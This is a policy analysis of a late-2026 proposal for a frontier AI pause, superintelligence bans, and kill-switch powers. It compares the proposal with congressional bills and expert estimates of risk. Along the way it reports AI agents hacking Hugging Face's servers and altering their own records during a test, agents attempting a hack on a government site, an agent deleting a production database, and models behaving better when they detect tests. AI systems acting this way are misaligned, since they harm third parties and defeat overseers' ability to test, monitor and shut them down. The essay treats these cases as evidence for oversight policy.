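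Altman agreed with Amodei the same day, and OpenAI also committed to letting the evaluators in. But he said that "pacing" does not mean stopping. He expected progress to remain rapid, though slower than it could be, because safety work takes time and money. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to the Associated Press article *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026).

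El-Sayed appeared on CBS's "Face the Nation" the morning after Amodei and Altman spoke out. He said the technology was developing faster than the work to make it safe and called for public oversight so that AI would not serve "the interests of a few", according to CBS News' *Abdul El-Sayed says public oversight needed on AI* (2026).

The October plan uses the executives' warnings as an argument for legislation. Avachat writes in it that the leaders of the biggest laboratories want the industry to slow down, "but no company can stop the race alone". This argument is strong because if Anthropic stopped for a year, its rivals could win over its customers and researchers, and somebody would still build the dangerous models. A law could make every American company stop at once, though it would not bind Chinese ones.

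Neither Amodei nor Altman had endorsed the pause El-Sayed wants, though he can fairly cite them as evidence that competition makes AI more dangerous. A company that spent two extra months testing each model would be pacing itself in Altman's sense, but under El-Sayed's plan it could not train or release any new frontier model until independent scientists had certified that it was safe to resume. OpenAI's policy proposals that month were closer to the milder parts of his plan, since they included independent testing and clear rules for reporting incidents.

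### The government websites

The October plan opens with the Hugging Face attack, the hacking of an Australian public health system, and what it calls "rogue AI agents meddling with" the websites of the Education Department, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. OpenAI disclosed its agents' activity on government websites on 25 September, more than two weeks after El-Sayed first called for a pause, so the disclosure cannot have prompted that call.

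It is also the weakest of his examples. Most of the activity OpenAI had reviewed was routine research, in which an agent opened public web pages to answer a question. Its agents had read public information on two SEC websites and public data from the Census Bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI found no sign that they had used SEC passwords, seen private information or changed anything, according to *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026).

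The Education Department case was more serious. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had attempted a crude hack on the website of the department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its website or databases. Transluce also found suspicious activity aimed at the Justice Department and the websites of five states, but could not clearly trace all of it to OpenAI.

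"Meddling" is a reasonable word for an attempted hack but too strong for reading public web pages. The episode is better evidence of how little anyone knew about what the agents were doing. Two months after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was still reviewing its agents' use of the internet, and an outside group was bringing it new details. In *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, DiMolfetta (2026) noted former officials' August warning that autonomous agents might get into government systems without anyone intending it.

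### Where the 10% figure comes from

The October plan says some forecasters and whistleblowers think the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next ten years is "as high as 10%". The figure probably comes from Hubinger. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that when he backed Coxon, he put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%. If so, the plan misstates his estimate by presenting 10% as the maximum rather than the minimum. Coxon wrote, without giving a probability, that the people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, which is a shorter period.

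Other well-known estimates are about different things. Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Amodei has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, has estimated a 10 to 20% chance of extinction, though within three decades, according to Common Dreams.

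Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% over thirty years may describe a smaller risk than Hubinger's 10% over ten years. If the danger is the same in every decade, a 10% risk per decade leaves about a 73% chance of surviving three decades, so the risk over thirty years is about 27%. On the same assumption, Hinton's estimate comes to only about 3.5 to 7% per decade. The two men could still agree about the next ten years if Hinton thinks most of the danger will come early, for example when the first superintelligent systems appear.

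None of these numbers is a measurement. An epidemiologist like El-Sayed can measure a 60-year-old smoker's risk of having a heart attack in the next ten years by following thousands of such smokers and counting the heart attacks, but human extinction has never happened, so there are no cases to count. Nor can anyone check Hubinger's record as they could a weather forecaster's, by seeing whether it rained on about a tenth of the days given a 10% chance of rain. One person quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) said that people who give such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling".

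Even a careful estimate is very sensitive to its assumptions. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 40% chance that humans would then lose control of it, and a 50% chance that this would kill everyone. Multiplying these gives 10%. Someone who halves each number gets 1.25%, and there is little evidence for which estimate is right.

Estimates also differ in whether they cover the whole chain or only part of it. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety research at OpenAI who joined its board that week, expects humans to lose control permanently if companies build superintelligence without better ways of making it do what people want. That is a strong claim about the middle step, but it isn't an estimate of the chance that anyone will build superintelligence in the next decade.

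Hubinger knows far more than most people about how these systems behave, which is a reason to take him seriously. But people who already think AI is very dangerous are more likely to choose a career in AI safety, so a high estimate from the head of a safety team is less surprising than the same estimate from a skeptic. Axios suggests that people inside a laboratory can say 10% to mean they are extremely unsure, while the public hears a safety warning.

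Some critics think the fear has no basis. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire (2026) called it "hysteria" and questioned how quickly an unknown researcher had become a public advocate for regulation. Others saw it as marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. That motive is hard to believe of Coxon, who left before getting his equity. Hubinger still worked there, but telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its most advanced future products would be unlikely to help sell shares.

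People who want AI to develop faster reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity, according to Semafor. This is a good reply to people who are certain of doom, but Hubinger could agree with it, because someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction may think humanity will probably survive.

The most substantial objection is that today's AI systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control, as the 2026 International AI Safety Report found. AI would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The July attack involved several of these abilities to some degree, since the agents broke into another company's servers and some altered parts of their own records. But the attack wound down after many of the agents' test runs ended, and they were only trying to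 pass an exam. The attack makes loss of control easier to imagine, while offering little evidence about whether the chance of extinction is 10%, 1% or far less.

El-Sayed's argument could hold even with a much lower estimate of the risk. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average, which would justify a very expensive precaution. But the same multiplication can make almost any invented risk look urgent, so a number that nobody can check should not by itself decide whether to pause. The case for a pause also depends on its downsides and on whether it would make AI safer.

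## The October plan: a pause on frontier AI and a ban on superintelligence

El-Sayed's pause would freeze the training and release of "the most powerful AI systems". Training is the long computation that produces a model, and release makes the model available to customers. Today's chatbots and coding tools would keep running because companies have already trained and released them. A company could also keep using a model internally if it had finished training it but not released it. This is a serious gap, because an internal model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

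The plan would also pause new AI data centers. El-Sayed had previously called only for local and state moratoria, while Sanders had proposed a national one in March. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. That law would have to include a provision that "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. El-Sayed's plan could use a similar clause so that nobody could argue that a minor AI law had ended the pause by accident.

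Stopping data center construction would make the pause safer by shrinking the jump in AI ability when it ends. Suppose the industry's computing power doubles every year and the pause lasts two years. If building continued, a company could train its first new model with four times as much compute as before, along with two years of better methods, and the jump in ability might be larger than anyone had planned for. But data centers also run AI for ordinary customers, who would probably face higher prices or limits on use if construction stopped. El-Sayed doesn't say whether a half-built project like the one in Saline Township counts as new.

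### What would end the pause

El-Sayed gives three different conditions for ending the pause. In the introduction to the plan that Avachat posted, he wants development to stop until guardrails ensure that "all risks to human safety are eliminated". In the list of measures, the freeze lasts until "real safety rules and enforcement" exist. In the next sentence, he adds that independent scientists must first certify safety.

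Under the condition in the introduction, the pause would last until AI posed no risk at all, so it would never end, because every technology carries some risk. In the same passage, El-Sayed calls for an end to "any further AI development", which would stop a small firm from improving software that analyzes X-rays. He probably doesn't mean either phrase literally, since the measure is about frontier AI, but a court would have to apply his words if Congress copied them into a law.

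Waiting for rules and enforcement is a more realistic condition, but it makes the length of the pause depend on politicians. Congress would have to pass a safety law and fund an agency. The agency would then have to hire experts, publish draft rules, take comments and defend the final rules in court, which could easily take years. If Congress deadlocked, the pause could last a decade without anyone deciding that AI was too dangerous. The condition also sets no standard for how safe AI has to be, so an administration friendly to the AI industry could end the pause within months by writing weak rules.

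Certification by scientists would make that kind of abuse harder, but El-Sayed doesn't say whether they would certify the rules, each company or each model, or whether they would all have to agree. The voting rule alone could decide whether the pause ends. Suppose each of ten scientists independently has an 80% chance of being satisfied. The chance that the pause ends is then 11% if all ten must sign and 97% if six are enough.

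The most sensible reading combines the last two conditions, so that the government writes rules and scientists then certify that AI meets them. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has suggested clearer wording, under which companies could build more intelligent, general and autonomous systems only after showing "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they had sufficient alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), control and oversight. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, recommended this wording to Sanders and Casar. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) favors it because it sets a high standard and gives companies a reason to try to meet it.

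### The permanent bans and the burden of proof

The bans on superintelligence and recursive self-improvement would stay in force after the pause ended. In June El-Sayed had asked only for safety reviews and limits on AI that builds AI. Less than four months later he proposed banning it, calling it a "doom loop" in which AI takes control of frontier research.

He also lists three warning signs: AI that resists shutdown, deceives the people overseeing it, or helps build weapons of mass destruction. The plan would bar anyone from funding, hoarding or releasing such a system. These are sensible concerns, but they are hard to turn into law. A ban on deceptive AI would clearly cover the agents in the July attack that altered parts of their own records, but it would also cover a chatbot that falsely tells a customer it has double-checked a sum, which nobody would want to ban.

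The same goes for weapons, since a chemistry textbook also helps people build them. Researchers usually try to measure "uplift", the extra help AI gives. They might ask one group of volunteers to plan a harmless stand-in for a dangerous experiment using an AI model and another group to do it with only a search engine, then compare the results. A ban would need to set a limit on the difference between the groups.

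El-Sayed would require developers to prove safety, and he compares this to how the government treats nuclear weapons and new drugs. The nuclear comparison is strange, because the government owns the weapons and companies don't seek approval to sell them. Drugs are a better comparison, because drug companies have to run trials before regulators decide whether to approve a drug. But regulators weigh the benefits for a particular group of patients against the risks, and they approve chemotherapy drugs that make people very ill. The drug comparison therefore doesn't fit a pause that lasts until all risks are gone.

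Safety is also harder to prove for AI than for a drug, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better during the test. Even without that problem, rare failures are hard to rule out. If a developer runs 3,000 realistic tests and the model never tries to escape, the developer can be 95% confident only that it would try in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 tasks. At a million tasks a day, that would still allow up to about 1,000 escape attempts daily.

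Developers should probably carry the burden of proof. They have the models, the records and the money to do the tests. If they didn't carry it, the government would have to prove that a system was dangerous before it could act. But El-Sayed hasn't said what standard of proof developers would have to meet.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

El-Sayed builds on S. 5493, Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would outlaw any system that meets either of its two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

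The bill also bans less advanced systems with any of six "precursor" traits, defined as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, and deployment includes a company's internal use. Unlike El-Sayed's pause, this ban would clearly cover a model like the one behind the July attack.

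Development of the most advanced AI would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, a company would have to submit a plan before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it to the public. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. That may be difficult because a model is a set of computer files that someone could have copied.

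The sponsors compare the bill's 20-year maximum prison sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The "corporate death penalty" usually means that the government dissolves a company. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, so an engineer who saw signs that a model could hack other computers and kept training it might go to prison, even if she never meant to build anything illegal. That is harsh when the list of traits is so broad. But a law that punished only intentional violations would rarely apply, since hardly anyone tries to build AI that escapes control.

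The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through international agreements, work with allies and export controls. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a similar bill in the UK, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law.

Several people at AI companies endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who also endorsed the bill, spoke only for himself and thinks the current path will most likely end in catastrophe. Their support makes it harder to dismiss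 the bill as the work of politicians who don't understand the technology, though a few endorsements are weak evidence of what most employees think. Some AI safety campaigners were more reserved, including Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI. He praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

### Whether the plan goes further than the bill

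El-Sayed says his policies "go further where the bill stops", which is true of the pause. Under the bill, scientists advise the new department and the department decides, whereas El-Sayed wants independent scientists to certify safety before the pause can end. He also adds the freeze on data centers, which Sanders had put in a separate bill.

El-Sayed would explicitly ban recursive self-improvement, a term the bill uses only once and never defines. But the bill bans any system that could automate AI research, even if nobody uses it that way, which is stricter than El-Sayed's ban on AI taking control of the research. The bill's list of dangerous traits is also longer than his list of warning signs. His ban on funding, hoarding or releasing dangerous systems largely repeats the bill.

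The bill's superintelligence provision is broader than El-Sayed's ban in one respect, because it covers AI that matches humans and not just AI that outthinks them. But El-Sayed would also ban anything that "could escape human control", which is a much lower bar than the bill's test of being able to overthrow a government.

El-Sayed says more clearly than the bill's sponsors that developers must prove their AI is safe, although the bill would have much the same effect by making companies get approval before deployment. His plan sets no penalties for breaking the bans, while the bill's are severe. Both El-Sayed and the bill would seek international limits, and his June platform had already proposed a treaty. His pause is stricter than the bill's, but his bans are mostly no stricter. His clearest additions are in other parts of the plan, such as the 24-hour deadline for reporting breaches.

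### Whether Claude Fable 5.2 would be illegal

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in November, shows how much depends on the exact wording. One way to compare it with people is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. The index measures how often AI agents do real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out.

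El-Sayed's definition covers AI that "outthinks humans across most tasks". Fable 5.2 falls short of this definition, because 41.3% is less than half and includes projects where the model only matched the professional. But the index compares it with professionals. Most adults can't design a building or animate a video, so Fable 5.2 might well beat an average person on most of the projects. El-Sayed doesn't say which humans he means.

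The bill counts AI as superintelligence if it can match humans on "a broad range" of tasks, which doesn't have to mean most tasks. A model that does as well as paid professionals on two projects in five could plausibly qualify, though its successes might be concentrated in too few kinds of work. The word "match" is a problem for the sponsors. The industry calls AI that roughly equals people artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and superintelligence normally means something beyond that. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios. If he was right, the bill would have treated Astra as superintelligence and banned it, even though customers could already use it.

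The other half of each definition leads to the opposite result. Nothing suggests that Fable 5.2 could overthrow the US government, so that part of the bill would not ban it. But Anthropic's earlier agents hacked other companies during tests, and a newer, more capable model could presumably do the same. A court might decide that Fable 5.2 "could escape human control" and is therefore illegal under El-Sayed's ban.

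A stricter definition of superintelligence would help. S. 2938, a proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, has a definition that includes long-term autonomous operation and "superhuman cognitive performance", according to the bill-summary website Congress Docket, so a model that only equaled professionals would not meet it. But someone would still have to choose the tests. Marcus considers the Sanders and Casar bill naive about how complicated this is and worries that authoritarians could exploit the rules. Companies could exploit them too. If the limit were 50% on a particular test, a company whose model scored 49% would have a strong incentive to make its next model do slightly worse on that test without making it worse at anything else.

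### When AI-written code becomes self-improvement

A sensible ban on recursive self-improvement would need a higher threshold than AI writing code. Many companies now have AI write nearly all of their code, according to Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, but they still need people to decide what to build. If the ban covered using AI to write training software, every leading laboratory would probably have to stop work immediately.

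Lawmakers could instead look at how much research AI does with little supervision. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its AI systems completed 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. A legal limit of, say, 50% would be simple to state but easy to get around, because the company decides what counts as one piece of work and how closely a person has to supervise it.

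Another possibility is to regulate the speed of progress. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this, which the company reaches when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. She works at METR but did not work on the estimate. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

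A limit on the speed of AI progress would target what people are afraid of. But METR needed months to produce its estimate, and by the time a regulator knows that progress has doubled, the more powerful models already exist.

Narayanan thinks that handing tasks to AI is very different from recursive self-improvement. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify clearly, while humans keep doing the vaguer work that connects those tasks, and he thinks this human work will limit the overall pace. METR's finding is evidence against part of his argument, because he had warned that automation might not speed up progress at all. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, the kind he expects AI to do best. GovAI takes the opposite view of the long run, arguing that companies can copy an AI researcher and run the copies in parallel, so automation could add the equivalent of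 millions of researchers to a field that now has thousands. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the remaining human work can slow down a workforce that size.

Narayanan would regulate the point at which humans drop out of AI research entirely, which he thinks is a better target than compute or superintelligence. El-Sayed's phrase about AI taking control of the research is close to this idea. On that reading, El-Sayed's ban might not affect anyone yet, since people at the laboratories still set the direction. The ban would need to define real human involvement, because a researcher who approves 200 AI-designed experiments in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.

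The bill is much stricter. Its sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which is almost exactly the first trait on the bill's list. Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw the systems that leading laboratories are developing now. This seems right, and it means the permanent ban would make the temporary pause almost irrelevant, because companies would have to get rid of the models they already have. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. When asked how it would work, he referred to the larger bill, which doesn't define recursive self-improvement.

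### The race with China

The most common objection to a pause is probably that China would carry on. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar admits that some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Marcus is open to a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but thinks a permanent ban by the United States alone would guarantee that the country fell behind.

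The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a good reply to this, at least for a short pause. Chinese companies can "distill" stronger American models by training their own models on the output. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and less advanced methods to steal.

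How long this would last depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. Suppose Chinese companies are eight months behind and would move at half their usual speed with nothing new to copy. They would catch up in 16 months, and after that the pause would hold back only American companies. So someone could support a one-year pause and reasonably oppose one that lasts until all risks are gone.

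El-Sayed answers that a race can't justify building something that might escape human control. If he is right about the danger, winning would only mean building the dangerous system first. But this argument won't persuade people who think the United States could control superintelligence, and it doesn't stop China from building it. The two countries would need an agreement to prevent that. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, has called for one on "basic inspections and safety standards".

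The think tank RAND recommends keeping options open, because nobody knows how the next few years will go. RAND's proposed strategy, as described in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), includes finding out who has large amounts of computing power and developing technology to verify agreements. A permanent ban doesn't fit well with this approach. But a pause would depend on this information and technology, so the government could start work on both now without deciding whether to pause.

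### Checking that companies have stopped

Large training runs are fairly hard to hide. A run on 20,000 chips uses roughly as much electricity as 20,000 homes, and inspectors could count the chips and check the power bills. Telling what the chips were doing would be much harder, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the operator's records or monitoring equipment, and a company could still try to split a run between several sites.

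A ban on recursive self-improvement would be harder to enforce, since inspectors would have to understand how researchers spend their time. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that outsiders can do this, but METR had Anthropic's cooperation, which inspectors would not get from a company that was breaking the law.

A compute threshold could define which training runs the pause covers, but better training methods would weaken any fixed limit. Suppose the pause covered runs above 10^26 operations, and each year researchers cut the compute needed for a given result to a third of the previous year's level. After two years, a company could stay just under the limit and still build a much more powerful model, one that would have taken about 9 × 10^26 operations when the pause began.

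Congress could let regulators lower the limit. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill uses the 10^26 threshold but lets the energy secretary write a different definition if Congress approves. Waiting for a vote each time would probably be too slow, and a falling limit would eventually cover universities and small companies. Combining a compute limit on training with tests of what finished models can do would be better, because a company that trained a dangerous model under the limit would still be unable to release it.

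### What a pause would cost

A pause would delay any good the next models might do. Casar is excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs and says the bill would not pause all AI systems. Aguirre's wording would likewise let companies keep developing narrow tools, such as a program that only designs drugs. But the better general-purpose models that a pause would delay might also help with medicine, by reading the research on a disease and suggesting experiments that nobody had thought of.

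A pause could be worthwhile even if it led to many deaths. If a two-year pause delayed treatments that would have saved five million lives a year, ten million people would die who might have lived. In a world of eight billion people, the pause would still save more lives than were lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. Anyone who puts the risk at 10% will think that is easy to achieve, but someone who thinks the risk is close to zero will see no benefit to justify ten million deaths.

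The calculation also assumes that the pause would reduce the risk. That depends on how people used the time. Safety researchers could study deception in existing models, and companies could improve their security. But if the worst problems appear only in more powerful models, researchers might learn little about them until the pause ended. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano warned in November that AI could take over within six to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. El-Sayed's plan would be stronger if it paired the pause with a large budget for safety research.

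Marcus makes the related complaint that the bill concentrates on hypothetical risks and neglects the harm AI does now. This has been less convincing since July. The agents that broke into Hugging Face harmed a real company, and they had two of the traits that the bill would ban, hacking and deception.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Some people would prefer to let companies slow down voluntarily, and the companies have promised to. In 2025 Meta said it would "stop development" if it could no longer operate its technology safely, and OpenAI said it would "halt further development". Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023. Sanders's office collected these statements in September and said that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back them up. That was a bit unfair to Anthropic, which had paused training in July after its own agents hacked other companies.

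Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from large amounts of text and other data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

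In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of its length. The exact number is very uncertain because it comes from a model of AI progress, but a low number makes sense. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so its next training run can start with better methods, and its competitors don't stop either.

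A pause required by law would remove the second problem, at least among American companies, and its end would depend on safety rules instead of a date one company chose. The first problem would remain unless the law also covered smaller experiments. El-Sayed would freeze only the training and release of the most powerful systems, so researchers at every company could spend the pause finding better methods. A year's pause might therefore delay dangerous AI by much less than a year.

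## The October plan: shutdown powers and a safety agency

A pause would stop companies from building more powerful AI, but it would leave today's systems running. El-Sayed wants a kill switch for those systems. Developers would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and cloud companies and data center operators would have to cut off access when lawfully ordered to. Regular drills would test whether these measures worked.

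The switch would be a set of steps rather than a physical button. A popular model runs as many copies on chips in many data centers, so there is "no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. To shut a model down, a company has to stop sending requests to those copies, stop the chips from running them, and cancel the passwords its agents use to get into other systems. Slowing a model is easier because the company can limit how many requests it handles each minute.

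El-Sayed includes cloud companies because many developers rent computers from them. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that a government with the power to order a shutdown would still rely on the developer to carry it out. If the developer refused, or an AI agent had locked out the developer's staff, the cloud company could cut off the machines. This would be crude, because a cloud company can't easily tell which of a customer's programs is causing the trouble and might have to close the whole account.

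Drills are a good idea, but they would be awkward to run. Hospitals and banks may depend on a model, so a company would probably practice on a small share of its users at a time. A drill can't show that a model would comply with a real shutdown, since models may behave better when they detect a test. Drills would be better at finding human mistakes, such as a forgotten server or a night shift that doesn't know it has the authority to act.

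### The AI Kill Switch Act

El-Sayed notes that part of this measure is already in a bipartisan bill. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on 23 July. It sets thresholds of $100 million in computing power and $500 million in revenue for the previous calendar year, and would cover a company only if it offers the system to other people.

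The revenue test could leave out the newest models. A company that releases a model in January earned nothing from it the year before, so if regulators counted each model's revenue separately, the law would not cover the model until the following January, when the company might already have replaced it. The Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year, and it could fix this by counting the revenue from all of a company's models together.

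The secretary of homeland security would give the orders, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency and after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. A company would have 48 hours to ask the homeland security secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. It could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. It would have to save the model and its records so that investigators could find out what went wrong.

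Any order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and the department would have to consider graduated steps, including slowing a model down, turning off one of its abilities, suspending it and shutting it down completely. For example, if an agent started breaking into other companies' computers, its developer might cut off its internet access but let it keep answering questions. Customers could also switch to a backup or an earlier version of the model. But the bill only tells the department to consider these steps. The abilities it requires companies to have are all ways to stop a model or cut off its users, so El-Sayed goes slightly further when he says developers must also be able to slow their systems.

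The maximum fine is $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating an emergency order. A company that earns more than $20 million a day from a model, or $7.3 billion a year, might find the fine cheaper than a shutdown. The department could also ask the attorney general to sue, and few companies would defy a court order.

A bigger weakness is that the secretary could give an order only after a "covered incident". One kind is unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Others are interfering with a shutdown, hiding abilities from a monitoring system, and pursuing a goal that the developer did not intend. The last is so broad that a regulator could plausibly count a case described in *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026), in which an agent deleted a software company's entire production database in April while trying to fix a login problem.

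However, the bill excludes events during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the test ended once the agents escaped, but the model still had no customers, so the bill probably would not have covered the attack. The sponsors cite the attack as a reason to pass the bill, but their draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, as Virtualization Review (2026) reported, which helps explain the gap. El-Sayed's version is better here because it applies to a developer's most powerful systems whether or not they are released.

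The bill also doesn't require drills or place a separate duty on cloud companies. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted to pass it before the end of the year. The Senate had blocked a similar bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, in September, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026).

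### The June order against Anthropic

Lieu argues that the government needs a proper shutdown law because it had to improvise in June. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license to give any foreigner access to Claude Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5. A US company had warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Without those safeguards, people could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them.

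Fortune (2026) reported that the order applied even to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone. On 26 June the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls four days later, after Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

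Lieu calls this "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies". The government had not defined how dangerous a model had to be to justify action, and it had no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. It may also have lacked the legal power to issue the order. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had published three opinions saying that using software remotely through the cloud is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

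The government also did not publish or explain the order, and Anthropic said that the weaknesses in question were minor and that other companies' models had them too. Because the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, some people suspected that the administration was targeting the company, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A law with public thresholds and a right of appeal would make that kind of abuse harder and a legitimate order easier to trust.

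Lieu is right about the process, but his bill would probably not have helped in June. Officials were worried about what people might do with the models, and the bill applies only after an incident. Fable 5 was also a new model with no revenue from the previous year. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to both the June order and the July attack, but the bill's text doesn't clearly cover either. If the same fears came up again, the government might well use export law again. El-Sayed's proposed agency could act on test results before anyone got hurt.

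### What a switch cannot reach

A shutdown order works only on copies controlled by someone subject to American law. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training. Some developers publish these "open weights" so that anyone can download and run the model. The developer can later turn off its own servers, but it can't recall the copies on other people's computers. For open models, the government's best chance to act is therefore before the developer publishes the weights. When Lieu argued for his bill on CNBC, he talked about hacking by "closed-weight models" (the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)).

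An American agency also couldn't force the shutdown of copies abroad, because foreign companies don't have to obey it and a thief who had copied the weights to an overseas server wouldn't. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with valid authorization, so that a government could cut off the computing power. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but are not yet secure enough. Every country with access to the most advanced chips would also have to cooperate, and chips that companies had already bought would keep working without authorization.

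Shutting down a model also doesn't undo what it has done. Turning off OpenAI's model in July would not have removed any programs its agents had left running on Hugging Face's servers.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks the whole discussion is misguided. He told NBC News that AI can't yet take over computers and resist being shut down, and that policymakers should require monitoring instead. The July attack partly supports him. OpenAI could presumably have stopped its agents at any point, but it took about a week to realize what they had done, so better monitoring would have helped more than a better shutdown mechanism.

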